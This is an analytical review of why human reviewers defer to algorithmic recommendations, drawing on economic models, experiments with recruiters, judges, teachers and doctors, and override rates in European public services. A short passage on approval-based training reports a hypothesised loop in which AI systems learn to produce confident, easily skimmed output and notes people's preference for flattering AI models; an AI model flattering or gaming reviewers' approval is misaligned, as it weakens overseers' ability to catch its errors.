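Economists call this kind of choice rational inattention. Their models treat information as something a person buys with effort, stopping when more of it would cost more than it is worth. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine*, apply the idea to people who receive a machine's prediction. In a yes-or-no decision where being right is worth 1, their formula implies that a person makes no effort if the chance that her first guess is wrong is at or below

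1 ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ)),

where λ is the price of information. At λ = 0.3 this cut-off is about 3.4%, and at λ = 0.6 it is about 16%.

The formula does not include a penalty for overriding, but one can be added. With λ at 0.3, a fixed penalty of 0.5 on every override, such as paperwork, raises the cut-off from 3.4% to about 19%. A penalty of 8 on mistaken overrides raises it only to 3.6%, because the reviewer can avoid that penalty by looking harder before she overrides. Blame may therefore do little to discourage checking where a reviewer can get close to certainty, but much more where doubt remains however hard she looks.

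In the model in *Human and Machine*, accurate but incomplete machine input always improves overall accuracy, although it can make some kinds of error, such as false positives, more common. This input can even make people work harder, particularly when they are short of time.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove that, for a broad class of information costs, advice never makes final decisions worse on average when the truth has only two possible states, but it can when there are three. In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a 60% chance of one that treatment makes worse, and a 10% chance of a severe one that treatment helps a lot. A doctor working alone finds it worthwhile to run tests. An AI then tells her for certain whether the patient has the severe condition. If the patient does not, she withholds treatment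 and runs no tests, because finding the mild cases is no longer worth the effort. The value of her decisions to patients falls by 17.6%, but she is better off because the effort she saves outweighs the loss in decision quality.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reaches a more pessimistic result with a model in which a job candidate is either good or bad. A recruiter sees an AI's assessment of the candidate and can make a fixed effort to learn for certain which is true. If that effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision, she investigates whenever the assessment leaves her between 10% and 90% sure that the candidate is good, and otherwise follows the AI. A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so she investigates less often and misses some of the AI's remaining errors. The accuracy of her decisions can fall as the AI improves, and rises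 again only as the AI approaches perfection.

The models' conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about how much effort a check takes. The two rational-inattention models assume that settling a small doubt takes less effort than settling a large one, while Dell'Acqua's model assumes that both take the same effort. His assumption seems to fit a reviewer who must read a whole case file to find out anything better, but his model probably overstates the harm because it assumes that effort always produces the right answer.

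### What experiments show about effort

Dell'Acqua tested his prediction on 181 professional recruiters, whom he paid their normal hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's actual test result. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, with one right about 85% of the time, or with a near-perfect one. The instructions stated how accurate their AI was, and the recruiters practised with feedback before judging the 32 applications that counted.

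The table compares the three most relevant groups. The figures for the groups with AI are the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Share of AI recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% |
| Correct yes-or-no decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

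Recruiters with the better AI spent much less time on each application than those with the worse one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. This suggests that the weaker AI made people look harder, so the title's image of people falling asleep is a little misleading. The number of sections that recruiters opened in each application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not clearly differ between the two AI groups.

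The evidence that less effort led to worse decisions is weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5), and the gap in confidence-weighted accuracy is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He notes that the instructions also described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", so the stated accuracy may not have caused the difference in behaviour.

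Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done about 11 points better by always following it. Their overrides introduced far more errors than they corrected. Extra attention helps only if reviewers can tell which recommendations are wrong, and these recruiters mostly could not.

The experiment varied the algorithm's quality and Lijo varied the stated error rate, both of which are q in the condition q × (1 − k) > C. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) varied C, the effort of verifying an AI's answer, and Lijo summarizes its finding as people weighing the effort of checking against the stakes. None of these studies varied the burden of overriding.

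The claim that reviewers check less when overriding is burdensome is a reasonable inference. People look less when they are unlikely to find an error or when looking is laborious, so they would probably also look less when they could do little about an error they found. But fear of blame might make some reviewers check more carefully before they override. A direct test would keep the algorithm the same, vary the burden of overriding it, and record how long reviewers spend on each case and which case materials they open.

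### Skills that decline without practice

A reviewer who stops looking may also become worse at finding errors. Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025), in *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can’t Replace Your Doctor*, describe a 2025 study of gastroenterologists in Europe who began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. They initially found more polyps with the AI, but when they later worked without it, they found fewer precancerous polyps than they had before they started using it. The study's researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention in its absence, but the cause is unclear because the decline could also reflect other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

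The study measured a decline in the doctors' unaided performance, so this part of the argument has the most direct evidence. It did not measure whether they became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, although that seems likely because both tasks depend on seeing what is on the screen. Doraiswamy and Benioff also mention research suggesting that people who rely too much on computerized aids scan the edges of their visual field less. This is more relevant to reviewers, because an aid that draws their eyes to one place may make them miss errors elsewhere.

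*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects such findings to Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. The paper concludes that overseeing AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. It is a position paper, and much of the work it cites concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, not people who review its recommendations.

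A penalty for overriding could make a small loss of skill matter much more. In the 1,000-case example, a reviewer who faces a penalty of 1 gains 0.025 per case from checking, barely more than the 0.02 she gives up to do it. Suppose she is out of practice and no longer notices six of the 15 errors that used to be obvious to her. Her gain falls to 0.019, so she stops checking, and all 100 errors pass. A reviewer with the same loss of skill but no penalty would still gain 0.034 per case and keep checking.

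### Errors that leave no record

An institution can also learn from overrides where its algorithm fails, but only if reviewers make them. In the example, developers who search the overrides for weaknesses would find 65 of the 100 errors when there is no penalty, 15 when the penalty is 8 and checking takes no effort, and none once the reviewer stops checking.

Some errors are discovered even when the reviewer complies. If a radiologist accepts software's finding that a scan is clear and the patient returns with a bleed, the hospital can trace the mistake. Other errors, such as needless detentions, stay hidden unless someone overrides the recommendation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's bail example, a penalty of 8 removed four-fifths of the releases against advice, and so four-fifths of the cases that could have shown whether advice to detain was right. The judge felt surest about the remaining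 releases, so they reveal little about the doubtful cases.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models how such gaps affect a supervisor's beliefs. The supervisor makes a series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and learns whether the machine was right only if she goes ahead. Under some conditions, she never works out whether the machine is better than she is and keeps overruling it occasionally. Sometimes she wrongly concludes that the machine is better. These results are theoretical, and the model includes no added deterrent to overruling the machine. But if a deterrent discouraged her from going ahead against the machine's advice, she would have fewer chances to learn whether it was right.

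### Approved errors as training data

The problem may grow if developers treat the reviewer's final decisions as correct answers. They could use those decisions to measure the algorithm's accuracy or to train its successor. The algorithm in the 1,000-case example is right 90% of the time, but its apparent accuracy depends on how often the reviewer overrides it:

| Reviewer's situation | Overrides | Algorithm's apparent accuracy |
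|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90 | 91% |
| Penalty of 1 | 40 | 96% |
| Penalty of 8, checking free | 15 | 98.5% |
| Penalty of 8, checking costs 0.02 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the approved decisions are the algorithm's own output. A new version trained to match them would learn to repeat the old version's errors, and would score perfectly on a test that used those decisions as the answer key.

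Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk with systems that learn from people's approval. If tired reviewers readily approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, training may produce more of both, which would make careful review even harder. The researchers call this a potential feedback loop and argue for it from related findings, such as people's preference for AI models that flatter them, but they do not measure the loop itself.

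Inflated accuracy figures could also directly discourage checking. A reviewer who believes that an algorithm is 98.5% accurate expects to find an error in only 1.5% of cases. If correcting an error is worth 1 unit to her, she would gain an average of only 0.015 units per check, even if every check showed whether the algorithm was right and overriding it had no downside for her. A check would not seem worth making if she valued the effort it took at 0.02 units.

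## Do people comply because overriding is costly, or because they trust the algorithm?

A reviewer who accepts nearly every recommendation may be avoiding the penalties for overriding the algorithm, or may believe that it is usually right. Lowering the penalties would help only in the first case. In the second, the reviewer needs a better idea of how often the algorithm is wrong.

Researchers can rarely tell from records of decisions whether reviewers comply because they trust the algorithm or because they fear the penalty for a mistaken override, since a recommendation tends to affect both their beliefs and the penalty they face. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that detaining a defendant would be a mistake, and a tool then recommends detention. If she trusts the tool, she may lower her estimate to 45%, which is below the 50% she needs to override when there is no penalty. If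 she trusts it less, she may lower her estimate only to 60%, but a penalty that makes a mistaken override twice as bad for her as a mistaken detention raises her threshold to 67%. She detains the defendant in both cases. Economists call this an identification problem, because the same data fit two different causes.

Burdens on overriding also tend to be introduced at the same time as the algorithm. A child-welfare hotline, for example, required a supervisor's approval for overrides. Comparing decisions before and after then measures the combined effect of the algorithm and the burdens. A cleaner test would keep the reviewer's information fixed and change only the burden of overriding, or add a recommendation that contains no new information about the case. A bail reform in Kentucky came close to the second design.

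### Adding a recommendation to a known risk level

Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could also report the defendant's risk level, based on a 12-question checklist worth up to 24 points. Scores of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. Judges heard the level but not the score, and took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

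In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the risk checklist stayed the same. If judges treat a recommendation purely as information about risk, the law should have had no effect, because they already knew the risk levels. If a recommendation also protects a judge who follows it, release without money bail should have become more common, but only for defendants at low or moderate risk.

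Release without money bail did rise among low- and moderate-risk defendants, by roughly 15 percentage points from 31%, while the rate for high-risk defendants barely changed. The comparison assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the law. They did so before the law, although the data cover less than three months of that period. Albright also left out offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since this would have changed the mix of defendants.

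A second comparison used defendants close to the cut-off score of 14. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. Besides the difference in recommendation, judges heard "moderate" for the lower-scoring group and "high" for the other, and the lower-scoring group had fewer prior felony convictions. But both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

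One complication remains. The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, so some judges may have started hearing it only then. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases. The recommendation's effect in percentage points is then

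6.2 − 0.2 × (effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high").

Albright calculates that the effect in brackets is between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, so the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. This is a 30–40% relative increase in marginal cases, since judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14.

Any judge could see that misdemeanour defendants who scored zero were low-risk, so she would have learned very little from hearing the risk level. These defendants' rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

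### Blame or official policy?

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the law. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as suggesting that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Paperwork can hardly be the reason, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying as little as "flight risk" to the officer.

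Fear of punishment for overriding is also an unlikely reason. A Kentucky judge who wrongly overrode the recommendation would have demanded money from someone who could safely have gone free, and if that person stayed in jail, nobody would have discovered the mistake. Her penalty for a mistaken override, D, was therefore close to zero. The law may instead have changed E, the extra penalty for wrongly accepting a recommendation, which becomes negative when the recommendation provides an excuse. In the general threshold, (1 + D) ÷ (2 + D + E), an excuse that removes half the judge's loss (E = −0.5) raises the threshold from 50% to 67%, as would a penalty of 1 for mistaken overrides. An institution can therefore create compliance bias by excusing people who follow the recommendation, even if it punishes nobody for overriding it.

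Albright mentions other evidence that fits this account. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their risk tool stopped recommending release. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes, a problem the Kentucky study mostly avoids.

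The main rival explanation is that Kentucky judges were following official policy. The legislature clearly wanted them to change their behaviour. About 90% of cases fell below its cut-off, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. A cut-off that matched their existing practice would have been 4 instead of 14. A judge might have taken the recommendation as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept, and followed it out of duty rather than fear of blame or trust in the algorithm. If blame was the main reason, judges close to re-election should have responded more than others, but Albright does not make that comparison.

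Judges may also have learned something about risk from the law. "Moderate" does not specify a chance of rearrest, so a judge who had taken it to mean "dangerous" could have inferred from the recommendation that she was too pessimistic. This probably explains little of the effect, since the rate also rose for zero-score defendants, about whom judges had almost nothing left to learn.

### Changing the label on a mistake

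Researchers can also keep a recommendation the same and change its apparent source. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, where the suggestion was too harsh because the fair mark was 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, where it was too lenient because the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a human colleague or an AI grader, then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

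| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. The reported 22% larger gap is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The adjustment accounts for differences between teachers, such as their age and how generously they had marked a practice exercise. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%.

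The label had no clear effect on lenient marks, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues do report a significant difference between the two scenarios when they analyse them together.

A teacher who kept the 5 would have left a gap of 3. On average, teachers closed only about half of that gap for harsh marks and little more than a third for lenient ones, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. Most of the remaining error occurred regardless of which label they saw.

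The experiment did not penalize teachers for changing the mark. They earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, whatever mark they gave. Some extra deference to AI can therefore occur without the kinds of deterrent that produce compliance bias.

It is less clear that trust was the reason. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is misleading because the teachers rated the AI grader's ability below a human colleague's in both scenarios.

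Goulas and colleagues tried to explain the effect with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. After choosing a mark, teachers rated the grader on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and the comprehensibility of its reasoning. For each rating, the researchers multiplied the label's effect on the rating by the rating's association with the final gap. For harsh marks, they attributed 0.22 of the 0.30 difference to perceived ability and 0.14 to perceived responsibility. These add up to more than 0.30 because the ratings overlap.

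This is much weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so they can be fairly confident that the label caused the difference in marks, but they did not assign the ratings. A teacher who had let the AI's mark stand might have rated it as competent to justify doing so, or a general respect for authority might have caused both the high rating and the small correction. Goulas and colleagues describe the analysis as suggestive. They also take the ability result to mean that the AI label raised perceived competence, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able, though by a smaller margin for harsh marks.

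Even a better-controlled label experiment would not isolate trust completely. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal of constant accuracy, labeled as either an AI prediction or the result of a commonly used dipstick test. Real differences in accuracy therefore can't explain any difference in how physicians responded to the two labels, but a physician might still expect more blame for ignoring one source than the other.

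### How people judge a reviewer who overrides

Mock-juror experiments measure that blame more directly. In Brown University's account of the brain-bleed study, participants judged radiologists most harshly when the AI had found the bleed they missed. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks this may be because people assume that AI gets everything right. Participants were more lenient when told how often the AI wrongly gives the all-clear. In cases where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

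If Bernstein is right, trust and cost are hard to separate. A radiologist may have a realistic view of the software and still defer to it because she expects jurors to overestimate it. Her compliance would then depend on how much she expects jurors to trust the algorithm, not on how much she trusts it herself.

The follow-up experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, changed only how the radiologist had worked. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only after. A hospital could use this workflow to reduce the expected penalty for overriding. But if its radiologists then overrode the AI more often, the hospital would not know whether lower liability was the cause, because forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer might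 also make them more confident in their own judgment.

Like American laypeople, German adults and physicians make judgements of this kind. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' judgements matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not lay juries.

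In the scenario, an AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy to a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher they rated accepting the advice than rejecting it.

| Participants | AI advised the standard dose | AI advised a nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | +0.71 | +0.13 |
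| German laypeople | +0.51 | −0.14 |
| German physicians | +0.72 | +0.28 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. They reflect both disagreement with the AI and departure from standard care, because a doctor who rejected the standard dose did both. In the last column, the two effects work in opposite directions, since rejecting the AI's advice meant returning to standard care. If the effects simply add up, averaging the differences in the two columns gives the effect of agreeing with the AI, which is about 0.4 points for US laypeople, 0.2 for German laypeople and 0.5 for German physicians. The physicians gave more lenient ratings overall than either group of laypeople, but rejecting the AI's advice lowered the ratings they gave about as much as it lowered those given by US laypeople.

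People who seem less responsible are not always punished less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants considered people who had followed a human's advice less responsible for their behaviour than people who had followed an AI's, but did not punish them any less. An AI may also be a weaker excuse than a person. In Kentucky, the excuse came from elected legislators, which might have made it unusually effective.

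### Whether expected blame changes decisions

These experiments studied the people who assign blame. Blame can cause compliance bias only if reviewers expect it and act on it. Some clinicians do expect it. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about legal risk when their own assessment differed from an AI's. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 clinicians raised the legal implications of not following an AI tool. But doctors can also be blamed for complying. One psychiatrist in the first study thought that a doctor who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. If doctors expect similar blame either way, fear of blame gives them no reason to favor complying.

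Almog's experiment with freelancers is the clearest evidence that reputation can change reliance. Freelancers switched to an AI's answers less often when a personnel specialist could see how often they switched. The AI was equally accurate for both groups, so the difference came from being observed. Here, concern about reputation discouraged people from following the AI, but there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't also discourage overrides if overriding could hurt their reputation.

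The effect of requiring written reasons is harder to interpret, because writing them takes time but can also make people think. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested such a requirement with university students who had drafted a proposal for a data analysis. An AI gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion relied on a made-up theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to justify each decision. Requiring justification reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41% without reducing acceptance of sound ones.

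Students had to justify both acceptances and rejections, so the extra work did not favour either choice. In the threshold model, adding the same effort to both choices leaves the threshold at 50%. The requirement must therefore have worked mainly by changing what students thought of the suggestions, even though Tao and colleagues found that many justifications were superficial.

New Jersey requires judges to give reasons only when they depart from the recommendation, a rule that could have quite different results. It makes overriding more work than accepting, and it prompts judges to think again only if they are already inclined to override. If overrides fell under such a rule, judges might be avoiding the work, or writing down their reasons might have changed their minds.

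### How much compliance comes from cost

The Kentucky figures give a rough upper estimate of the effect of blame on compliance. Near the cut-off, judges would have given lenient bail to about 16% of defendants without the recommendation, which added 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. The recommendation therefore caused about a quarter of the decisions that complied with it. For all low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share is about a third, but that figure isn't corrected for judges who had not previously heard the risk level. If some judges followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, the effect of blame must be smaller than these shares. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it, so they remained fairly independent.

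The difficulty and risk of overriding may well account for more of the compliance in other settings than in Kentucky, where overriding was unusually easy and a mistaken override was hard to detect. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flagged bleed leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. Radiologists do not seem to trust AI too much, at least in experiments. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. If similar radiologists deferred too much in practice, liability would be a more plausible explanation than excessive trust.

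Reviewers would still miss many errors even if overriding had no downside for them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of AI advice affects reliance, the AI was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, but corrected wrong advice in only 9.7% of all trials. They therefore caught about 39% of the AI's errors, and rejected about two correct recommendations for every error they corrected.

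## How many algorithmic errors do human reviewers let through?

The researchers in that experiment could calculate a catch rate because they knew which advice was wrong. Institutions that use algorithms for real decisions seldom know this, and most can report only how often staff depart from a recommendation. In several European public services, staff seem to do so in about 5% of cases or fewer.

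### Override rates in public services

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. People in profile II could apply for far more kinds of help, including training and subsidised jobs, than those in profiles I and III. The software recommended a profile based on answers to 24 questions, and the caseworker could change it. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, cites a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog group, which found that staff accepted 99.4% of the recommended profiles, sometimes knowing that a profile was wrong. Citing later research, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put corrections at below 4%. Both figures can be true, but a rate near 4% would be several times the 0.6% implied by the first, so the actual override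 rate remains uncertain.

Overriding took more work than accepting because caseworkers had to justify a profile only if it differed from the recommended one. The system also recorded each override. Both the extra work and the record would encourage compliance bias, though other things mattered too. *How Context Matters* identifies four kinds of influence on caseworkers' oversight of the same system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas reports that many caseworkers treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment.

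The official rate also misses some overrides. Caseworkers entered 16 of the 24 answers themselves, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that they sometimes used these entries to influence the result. The records would then show a caseworker agreeing with the algorithm. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such workarounds among staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly. Making open overrides burdensome can therefore lead caseworkers to hide some of them rather than give them up. Some of the hidden overrides probably corrected errors, but Niklas found that caseworkers also adjusted profiles to suit the unemployed person's expectations, which is different from correcting an error.

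Spain's VioGén system rates the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be abused again, and the police base her protection on the rating. Officers can raise a rating by hand but apparently not lower it, so their overrides can correct only ratings that are too low. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, but this outside audit relied on limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). Spanish officials also gave the figure to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers' behaviour may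 have changed little in ten years, or later sources may have repeated the 2014 result. Either way, the figure predates the current system. The police began using VioGén-2 in October 2024 and a new protocol in July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy.

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to rate inmates' risk of reoffending, among other risks. Its conclusions go into the reports that judges receive about prisoners applying for parole (Euronews, 2024). About 100 staff members act as "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues have entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Catalan justice official Jordi Camps says that validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more".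 This is an estimate from an interview, and it predates an update that the Catalan government planned for 2025 (Ara, *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, 2025). Validators may also have reached the same rating independently, so their agreement doesn't show that they deferred to the algorithm.

### When dismissing a recommendation is easier than following it

Doctors, by contrast, dismiss most drug-safety alerts from prescribing software, such as warnings that two drugs may interact badly. Dismissing an alert often takes only a click or two, while heeding it may mean finding another drug or phoning a colleague.

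In the threshold model, this puts a flat burden on accepting the recommendation. If accepting a warning costs the doctor an extra a, she dismisses it when

q > (1 − a) ÷ 2,

where q is again the probability that the recommendation is wrong. At a = 0.5 the threshold falls from 50% to 25%, so she would dismiss a warning that she thought was 70% likely to be right. A Polish caseworker with an equal burden on the other side (k = 0.5) would accept a profile that she thought was 70% likely to be wrong. The same person could look stubborn in one job and compliant in the other.

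A high dismissal rate does not prove that doctors are careless, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. If 900 of 1,000 alerts are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses 900 may have dismissed exactly those, or she may have dismissed all 100 that mattered and 800 that didn't.

### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate combines two kinds of decision:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × share of those overridden).

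An institution that knows only the left-hand side can't work out the catch rate. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them:

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors that pass | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reviewer B | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% |
| Reviewer C | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 | 2% |

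Reviewer A makes no mistakes, and Reviewer C does about as well as someone who overrides at random. An audit of the overrides would show that C performs poorly, but it could not distinguish A from B, because both have an override precision of 100%. They differ only in that B also accepted some errors. If an expert rechecked a random 50 of the recommendations each had accepted, B's sample would contain about four errors and A's would contain none. The approval rates that companies report for AI coding agents also don't show how many errors reviewers accepted.

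An override rate becomes more useful when someone has a separate estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong. The reviewer cannot have corrected more errors than she made overrides, so

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

The Polish system allows a rough estimate of this kind. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found internal documents showing that labour ministry officials tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. The ministry did not derive the three profiles from evidence about what unemployed people needed. Officials later changed the target to 70% and 15%, and estimated that the change would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed.

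If each person has one most suitable profile, the old and new formulas cannot both have been right about someone whose profile changed, so at least one formula must have been wrong for more than 5% of all unemployed people. With an override rate of 0.6%, caseworkers would have caught at most about 12% of that formula's errors, even if every override was correct. With a rate of 4%, the limit would be 80%, which would be much weaker evidence of poor oversight. Hidden overrides could raise either limit. The calculation also assumes that the ministry's estimate is right and that the law's vague standard of "appropriate" help identifies a single profile for each person. Still, it makes it unlikely that staff accepted nearly every profile because nearly all were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) reach a similar view of the algorithm from its design in *Are the algorithms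 misleading?* They say its designers used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions.

Errors are harder to define for tools that rate risk. A medium-risk rating from RisCanvi is not a prediction that an inmate will reoffend, so a validator who agrees with the rating has not necessarily made a mistake if the inmate does not reoffend. An official report from 2014 implies that 18% of inmates rated medium or high risk reoffended, compared with about 5% of those rated low risk, so the ratings did carry information. The other 82% of inmates rated medium or high risk did not reoffend, but even with 95% agreement, this does not show that validators pass hundreds of errors in every thousand cases.

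For the same reason, we cannot tell from bad outcomes alone how many VioGén ratings officers should have raised. About 8% of the women whom the system rated at negligible risk reported further harm, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of these two ratings. These are serious failures of protection, but officers may have had plenty of signs from some of the women that the rating was too low and none from others.

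### Measuring what reviewers accept

Institutions often learn about an accepted error only after a bad outcome. In 2018 a Spanish police officer reported a low VioGén risk rating for a woman whose husband had threatened her. A judge refused to stop the man from seeing their two children, partly because of that rating, and seven months later he killed the children. Such cases reveal little about accepted ratings with less serious outcomes.

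An institution can get a more representative picture by planting errors among real recommendations, a method called seeding. If reviewers override 10 of 20 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 50%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 30% to 70%. The institution must also count overrides of correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. The results can mislead if seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, or so frequent that reviewers become suspicious. If a reviewer accepts a seeded error in live use, someone has to withdraw it before it harms a patient or defendant.

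Naturally occurring faults avoid some of these problems. If a system accidentally produces wrong recommendations and someone later works out the right ones, researchers can see what reviewers did when they didn't know anyone would check. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* mentions a study from Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences and discount mistakenly harsh ones, a difference that a single catch rate would have hidden. However, nobody chooses which cases natural faults affect, so those cases may be unusual in other ways.

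### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, planted errors in a laboratory task in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

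The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%, but the researchers had edited its recommendations to get worse with each block of ten. In the last block, they also paired the audio of each heart sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken. The final column of the table shows, as a hypothetical illustration, how many disagreements we would expect from a listener who is right 75% of the time alone and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

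| Block | Right recommendations | False alarms | Missed abnormalities | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
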